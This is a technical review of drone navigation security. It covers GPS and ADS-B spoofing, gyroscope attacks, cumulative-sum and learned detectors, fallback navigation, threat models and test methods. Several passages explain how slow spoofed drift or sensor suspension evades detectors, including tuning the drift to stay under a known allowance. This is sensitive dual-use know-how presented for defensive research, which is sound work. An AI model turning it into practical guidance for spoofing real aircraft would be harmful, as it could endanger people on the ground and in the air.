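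If the spoofer moves the false position east at half a metre per second and GPS gives one fix a second, the estimate follows slightly behind. The innovation stops growing at about 1.4 metres, because 36% of that is half a metre, the distance the false position moves between fixes. The test value is then 0.3, so every fix passes easily. After 100 seconds, the false position is 50 metres off and the filter's estimate is 49.

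A cumulative test can detect this because the innovations are small but all lean the same way. The software keeps a running sum C and adds each innovation after subtracting a small allowance b:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + ν(t) − b)

Ordinary noise is positive about as often as negative, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. With b = 0.7 metres, the slow drift adds about 0.7 metres a second. If the alarm limit is 25 metres, the alarm comes after about 40 seconds, when the false position has moved 20 metres. (A second sum watches for drift to the west.)

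The limit is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. At 25 metres, noise alone would set off the alarm about once an hour. Raising the limit to 37.5 metres would reduce that to about once in 15 hours, but the alarm would take nearly a minute to go off, and the false position would by then be 29 metres off. An attacker who knew the settings could halve the drift to 0.25 metres per second. The average innovation would then be just below the allowance, so the sum would have no steady upward trend.

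Visual odometry could still expose the slower drift. As the false position moves east, the autopilot flies the drone west to stay in place. After a minute at the original speed, the camera has recorded 30 metres of westward movement while GPS shows almost none. If the camera's speed estimate is accurate to 0.05 metres per second, its distance is uncertain by 3 metres, and the two GPS fixes add 2 metres each. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 2² + 2²), or about 4.1 metres, and the 30-metre disagreement is more than seven times that. At half the drift speed, the disagreement is still 3.6 times the standard deviation. The software has to keep the camera's track separate for this comparison, because the filter's estimate already includes the false GPS data.

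A false position can also distort quantities that GPS does not measure. *Effect of GNSS Spoofing on GNSS-IMU Data Fusion-based Vehicle Pose Estimation* (2025) describes a test that combined inertial data from one multicopter flight with satellite data from increasingly different paths. The estimated velocity changed, and the estimated tilt changed more. Spoofing may therefore cause errors in a drone's estimated tilt as well as its estimated position.

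### Predicting motion from the motors

Another way to check a sensor is to compare its readings with a calculation of how the drone should be moving. A quadcopter's motion depends on its mass, motor thrust and air resistance. If the gyroscopes show a sharp roll that the motors could not have caused, the reading is probably wrong.

This check has to be fast because false gyroscope readings can crash a drone in a fraction of a second, while GPS spoofing typically takes several seconds to have an effect. Attackers can produce these readings with sound, as with the camera gimbals in the previous section, or with electromagnetic interference that corrupts the data on its way to the flight controller.

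*VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a physical model to PX4 that predicts the drone's motion from the motor commands, accounting for air resistance, falling battery voltage and the time a propeller needs to change speed. The software then compares each sensor's readings with the prediction.

Many earlier systems made this comparison with a cumulative sum that added the size of each difference and ignored its sign. Vibration makes gyroscope readings noisy, and noise in both directions added to the sum, so engineers had to set a large allowance. Wang and colleagues found that a false rotation of only 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) per second fit within this allowance and was enough to crash the drone without an alarm.

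Their solution was to add a moving average that keeps the sign:

A(t) = λ·r(t) + (1 − λ)·A(t − 1)

Here r is the difference between the sensor and the prediction, capped so that one extreme reading cannot dominate, and λ is the weight of the newest reading. In most of the simulations λ was 0.01, so the average covered roughly the last 100 readings. Averaging over that many readings cancels most of the noise but preserves a steady false rotation. VIMU raises an alarm if either the sum or the average passes its limit.

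In simulated flights, this detected most of the small gyroscope attacks that the sum alone missed. It made little difference for GPS, which vibration affects less. VIMU detected a fixed GPS offset in under a second, but took 7 to 9 seconds to detect a more realistic attack that changed both position and velocity.

The model can also replace the gyroscopes after an alarm. VIMU waits half a second before using gyroscope readings to correct its backup estimate, so it can delete readings that came in just before the alarm. The researchers timed each recovery until the estimated position was more than 3 metres off. When an attack corrupted all the gyroscopes, an older system with a simpler model lasted less than 3 seconds, while VIMU often passed the test's 300-second limit. The two systems lasted about equally long against GPS attacks.

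With false readings of 0.6 radians per second on all three gyroscopes, the real drone stayed up for about 26 seconds. That result, from only one flight, is much better than the immediate crash without recovery but far short of the simulation.

In *MARS*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) added a sensor to each motor to measure propeller speed. The software uses these speeds to calculate thrust and torque, which it combines with GPS and compass data to estimate the drone's tilt and rotation without the inertial sensors.

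MARS shows why the choice of what to compare the inertial sensors with matters more than the choice of statistical test. A standard filter compares them with an estimate that depends on those same sensors. In simulations of a basic sound attack, with the false alarm rate set to 1%, the detection rate using that estimate was 79.2% for a chi-square test and 93.7% for a cumulative sum. When the comparison was based on the propellers instead, the cumulative sum's detection rate rose to 99.8%, and the average detection delay fell from 0.63 seconds to 0.024 seconds.

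| | VIMU | MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors attacked | GPS, gyroscopes, accelerometers, compasses, barometers | Gyroscopes and accelerometers |
| Detection delay in real flight | About 0.02 seconds | 0.024 to 0.065 seconds on average |
| False alarms | Limits chosen to allow at most 5 in 100 ordinary simulated flights | Main comparison made at a 1% false alarm rate |
| Recovery in real flight | About 26 seconds in the air | Hovered within 0.27 metres of the target, or 0.47 metres in wind |

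After an alarm, MARS brakes and hovers until the drone is stable, then resumes the mission. It brakes because the propeller calculation is most accurate near a hover. In simulation, the drone completed a 10-metre route under all four types of attack, with an average sideways error of 0.36 to 0.64 metres, compared with 0.26 normally. The trip took about 28 seconds instead of 23. Three other recovery methods, including filtering out the noise, ended in crashes.

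Both teams created the attacks by altering sensor data in software. This let them repeat each attack exactly, but a real sensor exposed to sound could behave differently. MARS also relies on the position data being correct. The main real flights were indoors and used a motion-capture system instead of GPS. An attacker who disrupted the inertial sensors and spoofed GPS at the same time would corrupt both the normal estimate and the backup.

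False alarms are also a problem because each one can interrupt a safe flight. Simulated wind of 2 metres per second was enough to make VIMU's accelerometer check and part of its GPS velocity check unreliable without new settings. The wind did not greatly affect the gyroscope or GPS position checks. In another test, with sharp turns, the team had to loosen the gyroscope limit, and one of the subtle attacks became hard to detect.

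Research is also moving towards systems that monitor more than a drone's sensors. heise online's *SHIELD* describes one from Florida International University that uses AI to monitor the drone's control, drive and sensor systems and chooses a recovery process to suit the type of attack.

### Learned detectors of GPS and ADS-B spoofing

A detector trained on normal and spoofed data does not need a physical model. It can run on data the receiver already produces, such as signal noise, the number of satellites and estimated accuracy.

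Nayfeh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Modeling of GPS Features with Applications to UAV Location Spoofing*, tested this outdoors with real spoofing signals. They flew a small drone around four squares, with sides from 20 to 70 metres, and collected 37,506 samples, about half of them during attacks. The false position stayed still in some attacks and moved in others. They trained the models on three squares and tested them on the fourth.

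| Model | Correct, with location data | Correct, without location data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Decision tree | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| Random forest | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 91.2% | 51.7% |

Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, performed best after the team removed latitude, longitude and altitude. Coordinates can help a model recognise places in the training data, but they are weak evidence of whether a signal is real. The best model was also fast enough for a drone, classifying all 9,600 test samples in 0.22 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

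Testing on a separate square is better than randomly splitting samples from the same flights. The receiver recorded five samples a second, and neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. But the team used the same drone, receiver and spoofer for all four squares. The models' inputs also included the date and time from the satellite signal. The team could choose the time in the false signals, so a model might have separated the recordings partly by timestamp. An attacker could easily remove this difference by sending the correct time.

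Logistic regression has a published false alarm rate of 1.59% and miss rate of 4.26%. These appear to be averages over the three classes (normal, still and moving), so they don't measure exactly how often normal flight sets off an alarm. For example, naive Bayes labelled every sample as normal once location was removed, so it raised no alarms, yet its published false alarm rate is 33.3%.

Even if 1.59% is about right for normal flight, rare attacks would make most alarms false. At five samples a second, 1,000 hours of flight produce 18 million samples. Suppose one of those hours includes a one-minute attack:

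real alarms = 300 × 95.74% ≈ 287

false alarms ≈ 18,000,000 × 1.59% ≈ 286,000

The model classifies nearly 97% of the test samples correctly, but only about one in 1,000 of its alarms is real. False alarms looked much less important in testing because about half the test samples came from attacks.

Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If errors were independent, a run of five false alarms would begin about once in a billion samples, or less than once in 50,000 hours. But errors tend to cluster. For example, a drone flying behind a building can have a poor signal for many seconds, and all of those samples may look suspicious. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms over whole flights in many places.

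Jansen and colleagues trained a classifier on ADS-B reception patterns and evaluated it with a very large set of real traffic but only simulated attacks. It raised no false alarms on the 1,000 flights used to set its threshold. Even if it raised none on 1,000 new flights, that would show only that the false alarm rate was below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In airspace with 30,000 flights a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 90 false alarms a day.

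An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design an attack to evade it. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the detector's settings and injected the largest error that would not set off an alarm. This error was smaller with VIMU than with the other detectors, but it was not zero, because any detector that tolerates normal noise must also tolerate a false signal of similar size.

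Attackers can also evade a detector by stopping the sensor's data. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes attacks that switch an inertial sensor into a suspended mode. Depending on the sensor, the readings stop or stay constant. In one test, the ArduPilot flight software kept using the last accelerometer value, and in another, a small drone crashed. A detector that checks each new reading can't detect the attack if no readings arrive, so the software also needs a time limit after which it treats missing readings as a fault.

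### Finding the way without GPS

A drone that detects a false GPS signal still needs another way to find its position. ASSURE studied using the motion of the ground in camera images and variations in Earth's magnetic field to support navigation when satellite signals are poor.

The simulated quadcopter flew among virtual buildings that blocked signals from some of the satellites. Without extra sensors, its position estimate could be off by about 8 metres, which ASSURE considered poor for a drone. The team then added a low-resolution downward camera and an ultrasonic height sensor. The software calculated optical flow with the Lucas–Kanade method, which Davidson and colleagues had attacked with projected patterns.

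This gave accurate velocities as long as there were enough features on the ground. Combining these velocities with GPS improved the position estimate considerably, partly because the camera updated more often than GPS. ASSURE shows the improvement in a graph but does not state the remaining error in metres. The method also produced usable velocities from data recorded on a real flight, although the published result covers only a short period after take-off.

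Magnetic navigation can provide a position instead of just a speed. Between 95% and 99% of the field near the ground comes from Earth's core and changes slowly from place to place. Most of the rest comes from magnetised rock in the crust, which creates a local pattern that surveyors can map. The software subtracts the core's field, solar disturbances and the drone's own magnetism, then compares a series of readings with the map. For each possible path it computes

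D = (1/N)·Σ|mₖ − gₖ|

where mₖ is the map's value at point k of the path, gₖ is the drone's reading there, and N is the number of readings. The path with the smallest D is the best match. With too few readings, noise makes the answer jump around, and with too many, the software can settle confidently on the wrong path.

Magnetic readings do not depend on radio or light, which makes them a useful check on both GPS and cameras. But steel in buildings distorts the field, and global maps lack the detail a drone needs, so someone has to survey the area first. ASSURE's matching method also assumes that some GPS signal is available. When the drone has to navigate by inertial sensors alone, ASSURE advises against using this method and recommends others.

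These simulations therefore support using a camera to improve weak GPS, but they do not show that either method could replace GPS when it is completely jammed. If the camera overestimates speed by 2%, the drone's estimated position will be about 240 metres off after 12 kilometres, which is roughly the range of an MK30. That might be accurate enough to return to a large open area, but not to find a particular yard.

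### Sensors that fail together

Adding sensors makes a system safer only if the same event does not disable several of them. Suppose that a drone has three gyroscopes and uses the majority reading. If each fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will fail on about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

of flights, or three in a million. But if one flight in 10,000 encounters an attack that affects all three, that common cause produces a wrong majority about 33 times as often as independent faults do.

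Tu, Fei and colleagues (2018) noted in *Flight Recovery of MAVs with Compromised IMU* that duplicate inertial units have the same or similar physical weaknesses. Majority voting can make an attack worse. Wang and colleagues included a case in which the attack corrupted two of three gyroscopes, so a vote would discard the one that still worked.

Less obvious connections can also cause sensors to fail together. Optical flow depends on GPS if its height measurement comes from GPS, and ADS-B validation depends on GPS because it uses the drone's own satellite-derived position.

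| Comparison | What it can expose | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPS with inertial prediction | A sudden change in position | The false position moves slowly |
| GPS with camera motion | A slow drift | The ground is dark or featureless, or a false pattern moves with the GPS signal |
| GPS with a magnetic map | A position far from the truth | The map is poor, or nearby metal distorts the field |
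| Gyroscopes with motor commands | False rotation from sound or interference | A motor fails, or the drone hits something |
| One gyroscope with another | A single broken sensor | The same attack affects both |

An attacker can also coordinate false signals so that they agree. Sharifi and colleagues describe attacks that manipulate GPS and inertial data together, so that the false position hides the inertial error. They cite proposals to compare readings from GPS, inertial sensors, cameras and barometers, which would force an attacker to falsify more readings consistently.

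The main objection to using cameras as a fallback is that jamming makes a combined attack easier. To deceive a drone that compares GPS with its camera, an attacker has to falsify both in the same way. If the attacker jams GPS first, the drone falls back on its camera and can no longer compare the two, so the attacker only has to fool the camera.

The objection is most serious near the ground. Projecting a false pattern is difficult when a drone is cruising at 60 metres in daylight, but at the MK30's delivery height of about 4 metres, the area to cover is more than 200 times smaller. A camera is therefore a reasonable backup for leaving a jammed area, but less reliable for confirming that a landing or delivery spot is safe. That check requires a sensor that the same light cannot fool, such as radar or ultrasound.

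### When sensors disagree and there is no majority

When a sensor is compromised, VIMU switches to the next source on a list. For altitude, it uses the barometers first, then GPS, then its physical model. This works if the software can identify the compromised sensor. When GPS and a camera disagree and nothing else measures position, the order of the list does not show which one to trust.

When GPS and another position estimate disagree, the drone should treat both positions as possible rather than average them. If the two are 50 metres apart and one is right, the average is 25 metres from the truth. The drone should continue along its route only if both positions are inside the permitted area and clear of known obstacles, and it should not make a delivery. It should also block any automatic reset to GPS, since a spoofer can trigger one by waiting.

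A drone can sometimes test for spoofing by moving. Inertial sensors are accurate enough for a short test, since an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² adds only about 12 centimetres of position error in five seconds. If the drone moves 10 metres east and its GPS position doesn't change, the signal probably comes from a single transmitter that is not tracking the drone. A spoofer that tracks the drone could pass this test, and so could a projected pattern moving at constant speed, because the camera would still measure the drone's change of speed correctly.

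The drone's picture of nearby traffic is also unreliable while its own position is in doubt, so avoidance software should prioritize radar or cameras that measure other aircraft's positions relative to the drone. The drone should warn its operator and lower the accuracy value in its broadcasts, if they include one.

If the disagreement continues, the drone has to land while it still has enough battery to choose where. Returning home by GPS could take it to the spoofer's chosen location, and hovering could let it drift with the wind. It is usually safer to fly slowly to an open area large enough to contain both possible positions, using whichever inertial and camera data still agree, and to descend only if a separate height or obstacle sensor shows that the ground is clear. A crowded city may have no such area within reach, so the operator has to plan for one before take-off.

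## Threat modelling and adversarial testing

No developer can test a drone against every possible combination of false signals. A threat model narrows the problem by listing what needs protecting, who might attack it, where false data could enter and what harm could follow. Testers can then turn each attack in the model into an experiment with a measurable result.

### A threat model for a delivery drone

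Suppose a drone cruises at 60 metres, descends to 4 metres above a customer's yard and drops a package. It finds its position with GNSS, inertial sensors and a downward camera, and it detects other aircraft with an ADS-B receiver and forward cameras.

The analysis starts with assets, the things worth protecting. People in the yard and in nearby aircraft come first, then property on the ground, the drone and the package. The drone's estimates of its position, its height and the surrounding traffic are also assets, because the drone can keep people safe only while those estimates are roughly right.

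The drone is also part of a larger system. An example in *ThreatGPT* (2025) includes a scheduling server, a customer app, a package tracker and a monitoring dashboard. If someone changed the delivery coordinates on the server, the drone would fly to the wrong yard even with perfect GPS.

A trust boundary is a point where data that outsiders can influence enters software that relies on it. The GNSS antenna and the camera lens are obvious examples, but others lie inside the drone. For example, the software that validates ADS-B positions relies on the drone's own position estimate, which may already be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence in autonomous vehicles generally, where an error in estimated position can spread to object detection, prediction and planning.

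Each boundary gives the attacker one or more entry points:

| Entry point | False input | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS antenna | False satellite signals | Radio range of the drone | The drone's position, to steer it |
| ADS-B receiver | Invented or altered aircraft | Radio range of the drone | Roughly where the drone is flying |
| Downward camera | Moving light or a printed pattern | The ground below the drone | The drone's height and, for a pattern, its vision model |
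| Inertial sensors | Sound or electromagnetic interference | Usually very close to the drone | How that type of sensor responds |

The threat model also has to limit the attacker's capabilities, since almost any drone would fail against someone with unlimited access. In this example, the attacker stands near the delivery address with one transmitter and can track the drone. They have studied an identical drone but have never touched this one.

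The path from false input to unsafe flight then has five steps:

1. The receiver locks onto the false satellite signal.
2. The navigation filter accepts the false positions because each one is close to its prediction.
3. The estimated position moves east, so the autopilot flies the drone west.
4. No other sensor exposes the drift in time.
5. The drone hits a tree, a wire or a person.

Adding numbers to the attack path makes it testable. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) reports a simulated attack that moved PX4's position estimate by about one metre per second without failing its innovation check. At that speed, a drone hovering 10 metres from a tree would reach it in 10 seconds. Comparing the position estimate with the camera's motion estimate could stop the attack at step 4, but only if it triggered an alarm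 within those 10 seconds. The operator may be unable to help, because an attacker who also manipulates the video feed can hide the problem, as Sharifi and colleagues point out.

GPS spoofing, a dusty altitude sensor or a projected pattern could each lead to the same hazard, a collision in the yard, and an independent obstacle sensor might prevent it in all three cases. Developers who list only "GPS spoofing" as the threat could miss this shared protection.

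Software can draft a threat model quickly. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that uses generative AI. Its entry for GPS spoofing assumes that the attacker is nearby and that nothing verifies the drone's location, and it lists the impact as lost drones and interrupted service. This is a reasonable start, but it gives testers nothing to measure between the false signal and the lost drone. *ThreatGPT* reports a drafting time of 30 seconds, against more than 40 hours for a person, but this comparison does not cover quality. When Zhang and colleagues asked three language models from 2025 to trace attacks described in research papers, 65% to 70% of the results had no errors.

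### Attack trees, taxonomies and risk matrices

An attack tree starts with the harm and works backwards. For the delivery drone, part of the tree looks like this:

- The drone hits something in the yard if **any** of these happens:
  - its position estimate is wrong, which requires **all** of these:
    - the receiver accepts a false signal
    - the filter accepts the false positions
    - the camera check is missing or deceived
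  - its vision model labels an obstacle as clear ground
  - its height reading is wrong

If the analyst estimates the attacker's effort for each step, the effort for an "all" branch is the sum of its parts, and the effort for an "any" branch is that of its easiest part. Suppose an attacker can cause a collision either by spoofing the drone's position, which takes three days of preparation, or by fooling its vision model, which takes four. Adding a camera check that takes another five days to deceive raises the effort for spoofing from three days to eight, but the attacker can switch to the vision model, so causing a collision takes only one more day than before.

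The tree includes only the attacks the analyst thought of, and the costs are usually guesses. It also treats each step as either achieved or not, although in a small yard a drift of 1 metre per second is much more dangerous than a drift of 0.1 metres per second.

A taxonomy helps analysts avoid overlooking possible attacks. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) extends ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the research organisation MITRE. In the paper's taxonomy, tactics are an attacker's goals, such as reconnaissance or avoiding detection, and techniques are ways of achieving them. The paper also lists each known attack's target system, required capabilities, exploited weakness and impact.

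They then assign each attack to a category in STRIDE, a framework that Yu and colleagues attribute to Microsoft. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For example, a fake aircraft broadcast over ADS-B counts as spoofing. It exploits the lack of authentication in ADS-B and causes "manipulation of view".

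The most useful part of Habler and colleagues' work for a drone developer is a table that compares 26 capabilities across six tiers of attacker. They judge that even the lowest tier could transmit from the ground in the band that ADS-B uses, but that only the second tier and above could coordinate devices in several places. A developer can use the table to decide which attackers a drone must withstand.

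The taxonomy covers crewed aircraft, so it includes seat-back entertainment and pilots' tablets but not optical flow or landing cameras. STRIDE also comes from software security and fits radio attacks awkwardly. For example, the table puts one GPS spoofing attack under denial of service and an interference attack under tampering. "Manipulation of view" describes what the crew or software perceives, so predicting what the aircraft would do next requires a separate analysis.

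ASSURE's *UAS Cyber Security and Safety Literature Review* (2022) found 41 potential threats to drones in nearly 550 articles. It groups them by the part of the system they affect: the drone's hardware, its software, the ground control station, the network or the servers. The team rated the threats for each phase of flight but called the ratings preliminary and left better estimates of likelihood to later projects.

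A risk matrix helps developers set priorities. Analysts rate how severe an outcome would be and how often it would occur, then read the risk from a grid. ASSURE's 2023 study of GPS and ADS-B risks, known as A44, used the FAA's scales to do this for four types of small-drone operation. Part 107 is the FAA's rule for routine small-drone flights. "Dropout" means lost or wrong data with no attacker involved.

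| Operation | GPS dropout | GPS jamming | GPS spoofing | ADS-B dropout | ADS-B jamming | ADS-B spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| BVLOS in rural areas | Medium | Low | Medium/high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| BVLOS in cities | High | Medium/high | Medium/high | Medium | Medium | Medium/high |
| BVLOS near airports | High | High | High | High | High | High |

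The matrix rates ordinary GPS dropout above deliberate jamming in cities, which is plausible because buildings block satellite signals every day. Near airports it rates all six threats high, so it does not help a developer decide which to tackle first.

The ratings also depend on pessimistic assumptions. A44 assumed that GPS was the drone's only means of navigation and ADS-B its only means of detecting aircraft. A drone with cameras and radar might deserve lower ratings. However, A44 also assumed, optimistically, that every other aircraft broadcasts ADS-B.

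A44 also scored possible defences, giving up to five points each for cost, technical readiness, ease of use, size and power, and impact, and calling the total "effectiveness". A product with full marks in the first four categories could therefore score 21 out of 25 and rank as outstanding even if it had no impact at all.

### Why likelihood is hard to assign to a deliberate act

Engineers can estimate how often a motor fails by counting failures over many flights, because counting does not change how motors fail. An attacker, however, may choose the flight, the place and the weather, and may change methods after a manufacturer fixes a weakness. A year without attacks on delivery drones could mean that the drones are hard to attack or that nobody was interested.

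Attack costs can also change quickly. A44 notes that malicious interference with GPS and ADS-B has become more likely, partly because the technology has improved and become cheaper. A single published tool could let hobbyists repeat an attack that once required specialists, so past attack rates may be a poor guide to next year's.

Another mistake is to multiply the failure rates of separate sensors as if they failed independently. Even without an attacker, one event can affect several sensors, and an attacker who can disrupt two will do so on the same flight.

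A44 had no suitable numerical scale for these threats, so experts made qualitative judgements for 2025 to 2030, assuming tens of thousands of BVLOS operations. The FAA's likelihood scale is easy to misread because it counts events across all similar operations in the airspace, not per drone. If 10,000 drones each had one event every three years, there would be about nine events a day.

It helps to split the probability of harm into three parts:

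P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(harm | success)

Tests can estimate the second and third parts for an attacker with stated capabilities. They provide almost no evidence about the first, which depends on people's motives and opportunities. Stating which attackers the drone should withstand is more honest than inventing a yearly rate of attempts.

ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025) recommends a risk method that can work with little accident data, because data on drone hazards is scarce. The method combines the positions a drone could reach with maps of the harm it could do there. It could estimate the harm from an attack well, since drifting 50 metres is less dangerous over a field than over a school. But it would still need an assumption about how often attacks occur.

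### Tests at rising levels of realism

The same attack can go through four levels of testing, each more realistic and more expensive than the last.

| Level | What is real | What to measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Past sensor data | Missed objects, false detections, wrong distances | How the drone's reaction changes what it sees next |
| Closed-loop simulation | Flight software | Errors in estimated position, departure from the route, closest approach | Real sensors, delays and radio conditions |
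| Hardware in the loop | Flight computer, and sometimes sensors and motors | Delays, time to raise an alarm, time to recover | Wind, light and signals in the open air |
| Authorised flight or range trial | The whole aircraft | Miss distance, loss of separation, safe landing | Rare conditions and attacks too dangerous to try |

Recorded data suits early tests because every version of the software gets the same input. But the recording does not change in response to the drone's actions. Even if a false obstacle would have made the drone turn, the next frame still shows the view from the original path.

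Recorded flights can be the starting point for interactive simulations. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Surrealist, which recreates a real drone flight in simulation from its log, then changes the obstacles to make the flight harder.

A closed-loop simulation feeds each control command back into a virtual aircraft, which produces the next sensor readings. Testers can run thousands of attacks without damaging anything, but how they insert the attack can limit what the simulation shows. Jung and colleagues, for example, altered the position data between the simulated GPS sensor and PX4, so their test started at step 2 of the path above and did not show whether a real receiver would have locked onto the false signal.

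With hardware in the loop, the real flight computer controls a simulated aircraft. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) lists timing problems, sensor noise and slow motor responses among the issues this can reveal. These issues matter for security because a detector that raises an alarm within 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer may be too slow on a drone's processor. PX4 works with both types of simulator, according to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), so a team can repeat the same scenario in both.

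A flight trial includes everything that the simulations approximate, but teams can repeat it only a few times. Broadcasting false aviation signals also requires permission and a way to keep them from reaching other aircraft. For safety, testers usually choose good weather and an empty site and stop the flight before a crash, but a real attacker has no reason to choose the same conditions.

The measures need care too. Suppose that a vision model overestimates distances by 20%, and the drone should turn when another aircraft is 500 metres away. It will turn when the true distance is about 417 metres. At a closing speed of 50 metres per second, it turns 1.7 seconds late. Whether this is dangerous depends on how much room the drone had, so testers should also record the closest approach:

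closest approach = min |x(t) − o(t)|

Here x(t) is the drone's true position at time t, o(t) is the true position of the other aircraft or obstacle, and the minimum is over the whole flight. For other aircraft, testers can check the distances against the "well clear" limits of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically.

Both positions must come from instruments that the attack cannot affect. A spoofed drone's own log can show a perfect flight along the planned route, so a test that relied on the log would record the attack as a failure.

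### Searching for the worst case

Random tests spend most of their time on situations that the drone handles well. Search-based testing uses an optimiser to look for the situation that it handles worst. The optimiser tries to find

the a in A that minimises E[closest approach(a, w)]

where a describes the attack, such as the speed, direction and starting time of a false drift, and w covers things the attacker does not control, such as wind and sensor noise. E is the average over w. The set A contains every attack within the attacker's stated limits. Making A larger can only lead to an equal or worse result, so testers should always report it alongside the outcome. Smith and colleagues' simulation of false aircraft against ACAS X was a search of this type.

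In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) measured how much a search can help in testing drones. They ran simulated tests of PX4-Avoidance, a camera-based system that steers a drone around obstacles. Each test placed two box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 metre area, and the optimiser could change their size, position and rotation. The team followed the rules of a drone-testing competition, which count a flight as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle (*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, 2025).

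A single simulation can take several minutes, so Shrinah and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the closest approach from the shape and position of the obstacles. They used the network to screen many candidates and ran only the most promising in the full simulator. They searched first for small clearances and then for variety.

| | Simulations | Dangerous cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
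| Random tests within set constraints | 2,716 | 265 | About 10% |
| Tests chosen by the network | 900 | 375 | About 42% |

The comparison is inexact because the random tests used a simple straight route, while the network's tests used three competition routes. The network also needed data from the 2,716 random simulations for training and validation, so the method is worthwhile mainly when testers can reuse it on many routes.

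Reuse has limits. The network's typical error was 0.5 metres on the straight route but 1.46 metres, almost as large as the 1.5-metre limit, on a route that crossed the obstacle area three times. Nobody simulated the candidates it rejected as safe, so some of them may have been dangerous.

Many of the dangerous flights were also alike. Compared with 2026 competition entries, the search produced the most varied obstacles but some of the least varied flight paths. A hundred failures may therefore share one cause, in which case fixing it would be more informative than finding a hundred more.

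In these tests, the drone's sensors worked normally and the obstacles were real within the simulation, so the tests did not cover attacks on the drone. A security test could use the same method but let the optimiser also change the false signals. The search would then be harder, because the best attack depends on when it starts and how the drone responds.

### Why fooling a model need not affect the vehicle

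For each attack in their review, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph tracing the error from the false input through each stage of the software to the vehicle's movement. Each link in the graph depends on a condition, such as the software giving the camera more weight than the other sensors. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated only four on systems that combined several sensors.

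An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. If a pattern fools a camera model in 90% of attempts, the error survives sensor fusion in 30% of those cases, and it lasts long enough to affect the flight in half of the remainder, then

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 13.5%

of attempts affect the flight. A paper that tested only the model would report 90%.

Software that researchers leave out of their tests can stop an attack. In one study, objects placed around a parked car caused small detection errors, which made the prediction model forecast that the parked car would move and the self-driving car brake hard. Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement and may skip prediction for objects that are barely moving. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Apollo would make no prediction for the parked car, so the attack would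 fail.

A separate study found that sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame, so an attack that works well on still images can fail in a moving vehicle.

Later stages can also make a small error worse. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction model to use, so the car's predicted path disappeared. In a separate test, when they delayed the lidar data by one second, the combined camera and lidar detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A team that measured only detection accuracy could underestimate both problems. Because the data were recorded, the tests do not show what a real car would have done.

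Most of the evidence comes from cars, which usually have more sensors than a small drone. A drone with a single camera and no independent distance sensor has fewer ways to catch a false detection. For instance, the umbrella that Xie and colleagues used on commercial drones affected their flight as well as the tracking model.

### Learned navigation under attack

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward, such as reaching a destination without a collision. The resulting network, called a policy, can replace the conventional code that chooses a drone's movements, and attackers can then target those choices directly.

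Jung and colleagues attacked a policy that receives a depth image along with the distance and direction to the destination. An obstacle in the image may require a turn while the destination inputs favour flying on. Because one network combines these inputs, a false GPS position can make the drone fly on even if the camera captures the obstacle perfectly.

One study compared two attackers. The first could insert any position at any time and knew the policy and the current depth image, so it could try positions until one produced a command towards an obstacle. The second needed to know only where the drone was, but had to stay within what PX4's filter would accept. The study measured that limit separately and found that the estimated position could move by 0.1 metres in each 0.1-second decision step. PX4 rejects a measurement when its test ratio exceeds 1, and the attack kept the ratio below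 0.2.

In the simulated flights, an obstacle stood 100 metres ahead of the drone and the destination was at 150 metres, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. The limited attacker caused a collision in both layouts, while the drone avoided the obstacle without an attack.

These are demonstrations without success rates. The team measured PX4's limit in one simulator and applied it to the policy in another, but never connected the two. In a complete system, the drone's reaction would change the filter's next prediction, which might help or hinder the attack. Even so, the limited attacker is a much better test than the unlimited one, because its limit is based on a measured property of the autopilot.

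In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) tried to make a policy withstand attacks that were not in its training. Their simulated drone had to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles that reported their positions by ADS-B. During training, they gradually increased the changes to the policy's inputs. At each stage, they kept the errors in the policy's estimates of future reward close to those from the previous stage.

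Under fixed GNSS spoofing, the adapted policy completed 99% to 100% of missions, while the best of the existing robust methods completed only 20% to 24%. An ordinary policy without robustness training did better than the existing robust methods but much worse than the adapted policy. Training against one type of attack can therefore leave a policy more vulnerable to another, which is a good reason to test with attacks not used in training.

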